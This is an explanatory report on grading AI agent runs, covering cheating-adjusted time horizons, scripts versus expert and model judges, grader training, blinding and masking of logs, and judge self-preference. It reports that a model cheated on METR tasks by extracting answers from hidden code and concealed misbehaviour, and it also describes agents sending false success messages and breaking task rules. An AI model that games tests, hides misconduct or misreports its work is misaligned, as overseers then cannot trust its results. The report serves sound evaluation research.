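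METR summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. It calculated the horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

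The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. The figure of over 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

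Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a claim about reliability. Someone who uses the agent wants the work done within the rules, and a run that extracts the answer from hidden code provides no evidence that the agent will do so. This default can understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Undetected cheating still counts as success, so an agent that learns to hide it better will appear to improve. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat.

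A study should therefore report the cheating rate in each arm and show how the gain changes under the other two rules, so that readers can see whether it appears only when cheating counts as success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so both arms need identical instructions that specify what is forbidden.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

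### Comparing scripts, experts and model judges

In the study by Lù and colleagues, the best of the 12 model judges had a precision of 69.8%. The official scripts had a precision of 83.8% but missed almost half of the successful runs. The choice of grader affected the measured success rates of four agents across all the test sets.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
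| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

If the Qwen2.5-VL agent were the "before" version and the GPT-4o agent the "after" version, the experts' labels would show a gain of 9.0 points, the judge's a gain of 3.6, and the scripts' a loss of 3.2. The scripts were too strict with every agent, but much more so with the GPT-4o agent, which reversed the comparison. A strict grader is therefore safe only if it is about equally strict with both arms.

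The scripts' quality also varied widely with the task. On WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, they made no false passes and recognised 91.9% of the successes. On AssistantBench, which asks agents to find information on the live web, they recognised only 12.5%, though the experts found very few successes there. A script can judge success much more easily by inspecting the final state than by comparing an answer with a fixed string.

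*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* gives more recent figures, from August 2026. It covers 931 human-labelled runs by four agents in 68 phone apps. Six judging methods, each tried with five language models, agreed with the human labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of the runs. The most accurate method, also one of the simplest, gave the model the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots taken at regular intervals.

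These figures measure accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the much lower figure of below 70%, which is precision. Precision would also be higher for the phone runs because 52.8% of them succeeded, compared with a little over a quarter of the web runs. Newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but we can't tell from the two studies how much.

On the AndroidWorld runs, where scripts inspect the state of the phone, the scripts agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% to 92.2% for the model judges tested on the same runs. So scripts are not always as strict as Lù and colleagues found.

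Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. The mobile study looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods misjudged when using the same language model. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini, 30 of them successful runs marked as failures, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of them failed runs marked as successes. The Qwen judges often overlooked a condition in the task, such as "nearest" in a request for a car park, or accepted partial work. The GPT judges tended to rely on the last screenshot and miss evidence that the agent had finished earlier.

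Precision alone is a poor guide when choosing a judge to measure success rates. Across the 30 combinations of method and model, it had no clear relationship with how closely a judge's success rates matched the human ones. The best predictor was balanced accuracy, the average of the true-pass rate and the share of failures that the judge rejects, which had a correlation of −0.79 with the size of the error.

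Xue and colleagues obtained a similar result with WebJudge, a model judge that first selects the most relevant screenshots. They tested it on the web runs that Lù and colleagues had labelled. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0% precision, but its estimates of agents' success rates were off by an average of 10.5 points because it rejected too many good runs. With GPT-4o, its precision was only 73.7%, but the average error fell to 5.9 points, compared with 9.8 for the scripts.

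These results suggest using a script to decide whether a run succeeded wherever one can inspect the final state, with experts checking a sample of its passes and failures. Where no such script is possible, experts should label a sample of runs from both arms, and the developers can use those labels to test a judge before it grades the rest.

### How web agents came to look better than they were

An agent's developers can choose both the tasks and the grader, and easy tasks and lenient grading can inflate the success rate they report. The developers of two web agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a popular set of web tasks. Xue and colleagues built a new set, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade every run. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Browser Use on 30.0%. Three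 of the other four agents tested also scored around 30%.

Easier tasks explain part of the difference. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new set.

The grader probably explains another part. WebVoyager's model judge reads the agent's final answer, which may describe things that never happened. When Xue and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on their new tasks, its verdicts matched human judgments on only 73.9% of runs on average, and false claims in the final answer were a major cause of its false passes. The developers of Browser Use had relied on this judge for their WebVoyager score.

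Because Xue and colleagues changed the tasks and the grader together, their comparison can't separate the two effects. Rosset and colleagues kept the tasks and runs fixed and changed only the judge. On WebVoyager, the GPT-5 agent's success rate was 90.6% under the original judge and 71.0% under their own stricter one. For Fara-7B, the rates were 74.6% and 37.9%. The true rates may lie in between, since in tests against human labels the stricter judge failed about a third of the runs that people had passed. The gap between the two agents was 16 points under the original judge and 33 under the stricter one. Generous grading can therefore raise every agent's score while making a real improvement look smaller.

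### Maintainers and automated tests

Coding agents are usually graded with automated tests. A March 2026 METR study compared such tests with the decisions of software maintainers, who choose which changes go into a project. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent writes a patch for each problem, and the automated grader tests it.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They accepted each one or requested changes, as in their normal work, and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them where any pull request came from, though it acknowledges they might have guessed. In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers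 would have rejected.

A maintainer's rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad, because maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these patches but on average judged them to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

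METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted patches for 34% of the problems, the adjusted score would be 50%. All the human patches had passed the automated tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment. After this correction, the automated grader's scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

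The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. If reviewers recognised some of the human patches as changes that their project had merged, the baseline is also too high and the adjusted gap too large.

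Whether the gap is a grading error depends on the success condition. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests were wrong to pass them under almost any definition of success. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These are failures if success means that a maintainer would merge the patch, but not if it means that the software works.

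The definition of success can also affect how much improvement is measured. METR found that maintainers' acceptance of patches barely improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, while many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Test results alone would have shown clearer progress than the maintainers' decisions did.

METR's study is good evidence that tests overstate how many patches maintainers would accept, but only weak evidence that they overstate how fast models improve. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

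The study's blinding was incomplete. Reviewers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written a patch, but they had no access to the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. This probably made them more willing to accept both human and AI patches, so its effect on the adjusted gap is unclear. The study also covers only three projects and one agent setup. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers.

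METR assumed that the tests never reject a good patch, and partly checked this by having maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found wrongly rejected work on only one problem. The patches weren't a random sample, but METR's results hardly changed when it corrected for the error rate estimated from them.

### Recruiting, training and checking human graders

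Graders need to know the work well enough to notice when it has gone wrong. METR's maintainers knew their own code, and the six experts in the study by Lù and colleagues did research on web agents. The mobile study used nine graduate students who were experienced Android users. For the shop's agent, staff who handle address changes would be better graders than the engineers who trained it, who have a stake in the result and may recognise the agent's usual behaviour.

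Pay can also affect the verdicts. METR paid maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. Hourly pay gives graders no reason to rush. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would be a mistake because it would discourage a grader from reporting an error the others missed, such as a wrong record number.

Graders should train on runs with known answers. For one of their datasets, Rosset and colleagues hired outside graders and had them practise on 10 such runs before grading 106 real ones. Practice runs should include the cases that the written rules were meant to settle, such as partial completion and a confident but false closing message. They should also come from more than one arm, or graders may learn to associate one agent's style with one verdict.

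At least two people should then grade each run independently. If the budget doesn't allow this, both should grade a random sample from each arm. Lù and colleagues used a second grader only for the GPT-4o agent's runs on one set of tasks, so their 89.3% agreement is little evidence of how well graders would agree on other agents' runs. Sampling both arms is especially important in a before-and-after study, because training can make an agent's failures harder for people to see.

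Each grader should also receive a random mixture of runs, with equal numbers from both arms, because a strict grader who happens to get most of the new agent's runs can hide a real gain. METR sent out its pull requests in waves, with each problem appearing at most once per wave, so reviewers didn't see competing solutions side by side. Reviewers might still become harsher or more lenient after seeing the same problem several times, but METR found no sign of this. Acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per wave, well within the range of chance (p = 0.67).

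There are two common ways to settle disagreements between graders. Lù and colleagues and the mobile study had graders discuss the run until they agreed. Xue and colleagues brought in a third grader, as did Rosset and colleagues. Discussion can help graders notice a detail they missed, but a persuasive grader can also talk the others into a wrong verdict. Bringing in a third grader avoids that problem, although two graders who missed the same detail can still outvote the one who noticed it. It helps if whoever settles the disagreement has to cite the deciding evidence, which in the address run would be the record number in step 5. Either way, the study should keep the original verdicts.

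Graders may agree only modestly even after careful preparation. In the mobile study, graders agreed on 88.4% of verdicts, a kappa of about 0.77 if they passed similar shares of the runs. The outside graders hired by Rosset and colleagues had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the user's goal was achieved, and 0.36 to 0.45 on how well the agent had worked. The lower agreement on process is another reason to base the main claim on outcomes.

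Graders who agree closely can still share a mistake, so the study should also mix known cases into the ordinary runs without telling the graders which they are. METR's 47 merged patches served this purpose. Without them, a reader could have blamed every rejection on the AI models. A study of false gains also needs known failures. The developers could take a successful address run, replace the order's number with the account's in one step, and make the later records consistent with the mistake. Graders who pass the altered run have missed the kind of error that produces false gains.

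Known cases should appear throughout the grading period so that researchers can detect whether graders become careless or more lenient. These cases don't count towards either agent's success rate. A few known failures can reveal a very poor grader, but they aren't enough to confirm that a grader is very good. For example, if graders pass 1 of 20 known failures, the estimated false-pass rate is 5%, but the 95% interval extends from almost zero to about 25%.

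### Errors in the reference labels

Careful human labels still contain errors. After the outside graders had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the model judge's verdict and scores and asked whether they agreed. The graders changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the judge had flagged a failure that the grader had missed.

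This suggests that people had been passing a substantial number of failed runs. But some graders may have deferred to a confident explanation, and nobody independently checked the changed verdicts, so the results don't show whether graders were correcting mistakes or deferring. The rise in kappa between the graders and the judge, from 0.39 to 0.63, is also weak evidence for the judge's accuracy, because the graders had seen its answer.

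Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that the experts in the study by Lù and colleagues had labelled successful. They disputed 8 of them, or about 27%, which implies a precision of about 73% for the expert labels. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 46%. Rosset and colleagues applied their own rules, so some of the 8 may reflect a different definition of success rather than an expert's oversight.

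The reference labels and the judge can also come from the same team. The judge built by Rosset and colleagues had a false-pass rate of only 1% on one dataset, but the team had used those runs to develop the judge, and its own annotators had labelled them under the team's guidelines. On the runs labelled by outside graders, the rate was 8%, which is more believable and still far lower than the rates of the other judges in the comparison.

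Errors in the reference labels distort any test of a judge against them. Suppose that 80 of 200 runs succeeded, and that the experts pass all 80 plus 12 failed runs because they believed false closing messages. A perfect judge would pass only the 80, so its true-pass rate against the expert labels would be 80 out of 92, or 87%, and it would look too strict. A judge that made the same 12 errors as the experts would appear perfect.

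The labels themselves can show a false gain. If the experts wrongly pass 12 of the old agent's 120 failures and 24 of the new agent's, they will report that success rose from 46% to 52%, although both agents completed 80 tasks. Testing a judge against these labels would not reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to re-check a sample of both agents' runs against evidence that the first graders didn't use, such as the final state of the database. The sample must include runs on which all the graders agreed, because they may all have made the same mistake.

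## Hiding which model or training stage produced a run

Even with clear rules, some runs are close calls, and knowing which agent produced them can sway a grader's verdict. Medical researchers have measured this effect in human assessors, and two recent experiments have tested how labels affect model judges.

### Medical assessors who knew the treatment

In some clinical trials, one assessor knows which treatment each patient received, another doesn't, and both judge the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers used each assessor's verdicts to calculate an odds ratio, the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among controls. They then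 divided the unblinded assessor's ratio by the blinded assessor's. A result below 1 means that the unblinded assessor made the treatment look better.

The pooled figure was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose blinded assessors count 50 failures among 100 control patients and 30 among 100 treated ones. If unblinded assessors also counted 50 failures among the controls, a figure of 0.64 would mean they counted only about 22 among the treated patients.

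The unblinded assessors were more generous to both groups, but especially to the treated patients. They recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among the controls and 35% fewer among the treated patients. If the shop's graders erred at the same rates on 120 failed runs from each agent, they would pass about 22 of the old agent's failures and 42 of the new agent's. They would then report a ten-point gain for the new agent, even though the two agents were equally reliable.

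Agreement rates would not expose this bias. The two assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimates. The bias also varied between trials, with the figure ranging from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some of them the unblinded assessors were harder on the new treatment.

Other reviews of trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors found bias in the same direction. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* found that unblinded assessors who scored patients on a scale exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68%, although the interval was wide (14% to 230%). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) for outcomes measured as the time until an event.

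A larger and later study, MetaBLIND, found no average effect (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*). It covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, and compared trials with and without blinding within each meta-analysis. In the 46 meta-analyses where observers judged a subjective outcome, the average ratio for unblinded observers was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). That interval excludes an average ratio as low as 0.64.

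The results probably conflict because the studies were designed differently. Separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding, and Hróbjartsson argues that comparing two assessors of the same patients is more reliable. MetaBLIND's main analysis also counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded, which could obscure a real difference. But researchers may add a blinded assessor because they already distrust the unblinded one, so trials with both may show more bias than usual. Hróbjartsson and colleagues acknowledge that their 21 trials do not represent medical trials in general.

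Later work has not settled the question. *The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits, with moderate certainty from within-trial comparisons and low certainty from between-trial comparisons. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and again found no average effect of unblinded assessors (1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07).

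The comparisons within trials are good evidence that knowing the treatment can change verdicts. MetaBLIND gives reason not to assume that it always does, or that the effect has a standard size. Moustgaard and colleagues still advise researchers to blind their trials, and the case for blinding is easier to make for agent runs because masking a log takes little effort.

Developers can also measure how much labels affect grades in their own study by having comparable graders mark the same runs with and without them. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical method reliably corrects for this bias once it has entered a trial, but developers who kept their logs can mask them and have new graders mark the runs.

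### Model judges that saw a label

Model judges respond to labels too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote short blog posts on the same ten titles. All three models then voted for the best post on each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The table gives the share of votes each judge gave its own posts.

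| Judge | No label | Its own name | Another model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% (as "Claude") |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 18% (as "Gemini") |

Gemini voted for its own posts 11% of the time when they carried its name and 51% of the time when the same posts carried Claude's. Ratings changed less than votes, by up to 12 percentage points.

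The study covered only 30 posts and included no significance tests. The labels on the competing posts changed at the same time, so each figure reflects all three labels. Because the labels named well-known products, the results can't separate a judge's bias about itself from its bias about a brand.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided brand names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to pick 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, and repeated this 30 times with each model. The same ten models then judged the selections on 7-point scales. The models had written no text for the selections, so writing style could not influence the scores.

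For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally without labels. One selection in each pair was the judge's own and the other came from another model. The judge then scored each selection under both of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", regardless of which was true.

Labelling work "your own selection" raised its average score by 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's. The work's true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, well within the range of chance. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. Six raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the former, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the latter.

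Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full research proposals. The label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

Both experiments show that a few words about the source can change a judge's score for identical work. Neither used labels such as "before training" and "after training" or asked for a pass or fail verdict on an agent's run, so they don't measure how many points a checkpoint label would add. Labels are a risk mainly when they differ between the arms. If the prompt calls every run the work of "another language model", the judge may mark all of them down, but much of that effect should cancel when the developers subtract one success rate from the other.

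### Masking the runs step by step

Someone who will not grade should prepare the runs, preferably with a script that treats both arms identically.

1. Remove the names of the model and its developer, checkpoint numbers, file paths, dates and times. Remove every earlier score as well, including the reward from training and the checker's result.
2. Replace the system prompt (the standing instructions that developers give an agent) with the rules that the grader needs to know.
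3. Convert the logs to one format, with the same step numbers, tool names and limit on length.
4. Give each run a random code. If the old agent's runs are numbered 1 to 200 and the new agent's 201 to 400, graders will soon notice.
5. Shuffle the runs from both arms together. If graders compare runs in pairs, vary which arm comes first.
6. Leave the key, which matches codes to arms, with someone who does not grade, and store it where a judge with tools can't open it.
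7. Lock the verdicts, and any decisions to exclude runs, before anyone opens the key.

Here is part of the address run before and after masking.

| Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|
| File: recovery-training/checkpoint-4200/run-137 | Run K7Q2 |
| Model: shop-agent-v2-final; started 14 September, 02:11 | (removed) |
| Score from training judge: 0.94 | (removed) |
| System prompt: "You are ShopAgent v2. After an error, wait and retry. Never remove a lock." | Rule: the agent must not remove a lock |
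| 02:11:31 update_record 8840: status=error, reason=locked | Step 3: wrote new address to record 8840. Error: record locked |
| 02:11:52 get_record 8840: old address, locked=false | Step 4: read record 8840. Old address, lock released |
| 02:11:58 update_record 5512: status=ok | Step 5: wrote new address to record 5512. "Updated" |
| Closing message: "ShopAgent v2 here. Your account and your order both have the new address." | Closing message: "Your account and your order both have the new address." |

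The masked version keeps everything relevant to the verdict, including the record numbers. A script that deleted every four-digit number to hide checkpoint 4200 would also delete 5512 and 8840, and no grader could see the mistake in step 5.

The marks that masking leaves can also reveal which agent produced a run. If only the new agent introduces itself by name, a note saying "name removed" will appear only in its runs. The script here therefore deletes the whole greeting, which is irrelevant to the task. Cutting long logs causes the same problem if one agent's runs are usually longer, because the note "log shortened" will appear more often in that agent's runs.

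A grader has to know what the system prompt forbade the agent to do. But if only the agent trained for recovery was advised to wait and retry, showing the grader that advice would identify the agent. Such a difference between prompts would also be a bigger problem for the study than the loss of blinding, because the developers couldn't tell whether training or the prompt produced the gain.

Removing times can also remove evidence. If the task has a deadline, the log should still show the time elapsed since the run began, even though a judge may recognise a faster model from it.

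Some studies already use much of this procedure. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared work by AI systems with work by human experts in *Joules-to-GDP*. They passed both through the same software, which extracted the content and images for a model judge, and balanced the order in which the judge saw them. Hróbjartsson and colleagues blinded members of their own team by blanking out the results in the published papers before those members rated how subjective each trial's outcomes were.

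After developers learn which agent produced each run, they may find a mistake, such as a log that belonged to a different task. They should correct it, but report the new agent's gain with and without the correction, because they may have looked harder for mistakes that lowered its score than for mistakes that raised it.

### Why the source may still be recognisable

Masking removes the information developers attached to a run, but the agent's behaviour remains and may still reveal the model or training stage. Medical trials have a similar problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors had clearly discovered the treatment, for example from an X-ray that showed the ceramic material used in the new procedure.

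OpenAI's researchers also had trouble hiding which model produced the work in GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets, reports and slides. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to rank unlabelled work by AI models and people. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

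A search for model names would have caught the name "Grok", but style is much harder to remove, and even changing it may not be enough. In the story experiment, every model chose from the same 200 ready-made sentences, yet a simple program could often identify the model from its choices alone. The program compared each selection with the five most similar ones and guessed the model from those. Chae and colleagues report that it was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Their judges may not have picked up the same signal.

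Agent runs contain many more clues of this kind, and training often changes them. In one set of tests covered below, training increased the average length of an agent's runs from about 25 turns to 86. After reading a few dozen runs, a grader could use length alone to sort many of the rest by whether they came from before or after training.

Graders can also recognise a source from their own experience, as METR's maintainers or the shop's engineers might.

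Showing graders less material also helps hide which model produced a run. A grader who sees only the final database and the closing message can't recognise an agent by its retries. But some failures, such as removing a lock and then putting it back, are visible only in the log. One group can grade the outcome from the final state while another checks the full logs for forbidden actions.

### Asking graders to guess the arm

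Developers usually test whether masking worked by asking graders to guess which model or training stage produced each run. Graders should guess only after finalizing their verdicts, because the question encourages them to look for clues. For a model judge, developers can ask the question in a separate session.

Suppose a grader marks 100 runs from each of the shop's two agents, then guesses which agent produced each run and gets 116 of the 200 right, or 58%. Random guessing would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. It would land at least 16 away from 100 only about 3% of the time, so the grader probably did better than chance.

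But this doesn't prove that the masking failed. Suppose that the grader found no clue to the agent's identity, passed 40 of the old agent's runs and 56 of the new agent's, and simply assumed that successful runs came from the new agent. That rule gets the new agent's 56 passes and the old agent's 60 failures right, for a total of 116. With equal numbers of runs in each arm, anyone who guesses this way will be right in a share of cases equal to

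0.5 + (q₂ − q₁)/2

where q₁ and q₂ are the old and new pass rates. The larger the real improvement, the better the guesses, even with perfect masking.

The guesses are easier to interpret when broken down by verdict. Here are two graders who gave the same verdicts and each guessed 116 runs correctly.

| Runs | Grader A guessed "new" | Grader B guessed "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent, passed | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
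| New agent, passed | 56 of 56 | 26 of 56 |
| Old agent, failed | 0 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| New agent, failed | 0 of 44 | 26 of 44 |

Grader A's guesses follow the verdicts exactly, so they provide no evidence that A used any other clue. Grader B could not tell the agents apart when they succeeded. But among the runs marked as failures, B guessed "new" for 59% of the new agent's runs and 25% of the old agent's. Something in the failed runs, perhaps the new agent's habit of retrying, helped B tell the agents apart.

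Grader A's guesses may still have influenced the grades. A might have recognised the new agent's style and passed its doubtful runs for that reason, and the guesses would look the same. To separate the two explanations, the developers need runs whose true results they know independently of the graders. They could use the database to identify failed runs from both arms, then ask people who aren't grading the study to guess which agent produced each one. Since none of these runs succeeded, success can't explain a correct guess. If the guesses still beat chance, the developers should check whether the study's graders passed more of the new agent's confirmed failures than the old agent's.

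That comparison matters more than the guesses, because a grader may apply the rules fairly even after recognising every run, or may pass more of the new agent's failures without recognising any.

Guesses that are right about as often as chance are only weak evidence that the source of the runs is hidden. Suppose the agent names itself in 10% of 200 runs and the other 90% reveal nothing. A grader choosing between two sources would then be right on about 110 runs, or 55%, which is too close to 100 to rule out chance. A biased grader could still score the 20 revealing runs unfairly. The developers should therefore also ask graders what they based their guesses on. Even one answer such as "it says its name" justifies searching all the logs again.

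### Rewriting runs in a neutral style

If style reveals the agent, another model could rewrite every run in the same plain voice. Chae and colleagues did this with their 90 research proposals, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges. Patwardhan and colleagues did not change GDPval's samples because they wanted to preserve the models' original work.

Rewriting suits research proposals, which judges assess mainly for their ideas, but it is riskier for an agent's run, where one detail can decide the verdict. If the rewriting model summarised step 5 of the address run as "retried the update", it would remove the only visible sign of the mistake. If it changed 5512 to 8840 because the agent obviously meant 8840, it would make a failure look like a success. It could also soften a false statement to the customer into a vague one that no longer breaks the rules.

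Style is sometimes part of the work being graded. GDPval's experts considered structure, format and appearance as well as accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout. Putting every document into the same format would have hidden that strength. For the shop's agent, a clear message to the customer is also part of good service, though it doesn't affect whether the order has the right address.

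The safest compromise is to remove or rewrite only the agent's reasoning and leave its tool calls, their results and its closing message word for word. This hides many of the agent's verbal habits and keeps the evidence that determines the grade for most runs. Judges can still see the retries and the length of the run, and a persuasive closing message can sway them as much as before.

Developers who rewrite more than this should test the rewriting model first. They can plant wrong record numbers, missing steps and false claims in some runs from each arm, then check that every error remains after rewriting. They should also have the judge grade a sample of real runs in both the original and rewritten versions. If the gain is smaller in the rewritten versions, the original style may have inflated it, or the rewriting may have removed evidence of real successes. Checking the changed verdicts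 against the database would show which explanation is right.

### A trained agent under a blinded judge

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, used a blinded model judge to measure a large gain from training. They built 112,686 professional tasks, had a strong model, GLM-5.3, attempt them, and trained smaller Qwen models, which they call WorkPilot, to imitate its work. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged work on GDPval's 220 tasks.

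For each comparison, the judge saw the task, its reference files and two anonymised submissions, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers balanced the order of the submissions. The judge saw the finished work but not the steps behind it, so it could not identify the trained model directly from the increase from 25 turns to 86.

The researchers reported the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings implies how often one side should beat the other. One model's rating rose from 879 before training to 1565 after. By the paper's formula, its expected score against GLM-5.3 rose from about 1% to about 38%, with a tie counting as half a win.

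The judge's prompt states that the identities are hidden and forbids the judge to infer them from style, file names, metadata or any self-description in a submission. This instruction is sensible because it prohibits explicit reasoning such as "this looks like GLM, so it is probably better", and readers can check the judge's explanations for violations.

Telling a judge to ignore which model or training stage produced a run doesn't remove the clues. Developers should delete identifying file names and metadata rather than rely on the judge to ignore them. The writing style will remain, and a judge can favour a familiar style without considering who wrote the text. The judge's explanations may not reveal this bias, because a judge can give plausible reasons for a preference that has another cause.

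Style matters more than usual here because the models were trained to imitate other models. Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model on the same 30,000 tasks with two different teachers. In testing, the model taught by GLM-5.3 averaged about 100 turns per task, and the one taught by a DeepSeek model averaged about 54. GLM-5.3 itself also took more turns than the DeepSeek teacher. If working habits pass from teacher to student, writing and layout habits probably do too. The student of GLM-5.3 scored 235 points higher, but blinded grading doesn't show how much of that gap came from better work and how much from the judge's bias toward its style.

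The choice of comparison models complicates the ratings. The researchers estimated most ratings by comparing each trained model with GLM-5.3, its own teacher, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. A judge's preference for GLM's style should largely cancel in the first comparison, because both submissions may share that style, but not in the second. The DeepSeek model also helped determine the training examples. For the 5% of tasks with the longest attempts, the researchers kept GLM's work only if a judge preferred it to the DeepSeek model's. On those tasks, the trained model learned from work that had already been preferred over the DeepSeek model's in a comparison similar to the one later used for rating. Hiding names does not remove this overlap, though the small share of tasks limits its effect.

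The rating of 879 came from a public leaderboard, while Zeng and colleagues estimated the 1565 themselves. When they tested their method on ten models with official ratings, nine of the estimates were within 40 points of the official figure. An error of that size can't explain a gain of 686 points.

Style is also unlikely to explain most of the gain. The same model improved on three other sets of professional tasks, which used different scoring methods and, where they needed a judge, a different judge. On one of them, JobBench, its score rose from 28.9 to 62.4. So the evidence that training helped is strong, but the exact size of the gain on GDPval is less certain.

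Developers who rely on a similar instruction can test it with false labels, as Chae and colleagues did. The judge would grade each run in a masked sample twice, once with a note attributing it to the old agent and once with a note attributing it to the new one, with the instruction in the prompt both times. Any consistent difference in the verdicts must come from the note. If the instruction can't stop the judge from acting on an explicit label, developers have little reason to trust it against subtler clues. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge can probably ignore a label, but it may still be responding to the agent's style.

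## Judges that favour their own model family

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score output from itself or its family higher than the output deserves. A family here means the models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. If the shop's agent and its judge are both Claude models, the judge may pass failed runs that a judge from another family would fail. Hiding the agent's name may not prevent this, because the judge can still respond to how the agent writes and works.

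### Two explanations for the bias

A judge may recognise its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy.

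The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 training examples raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths, showed the same relationship.

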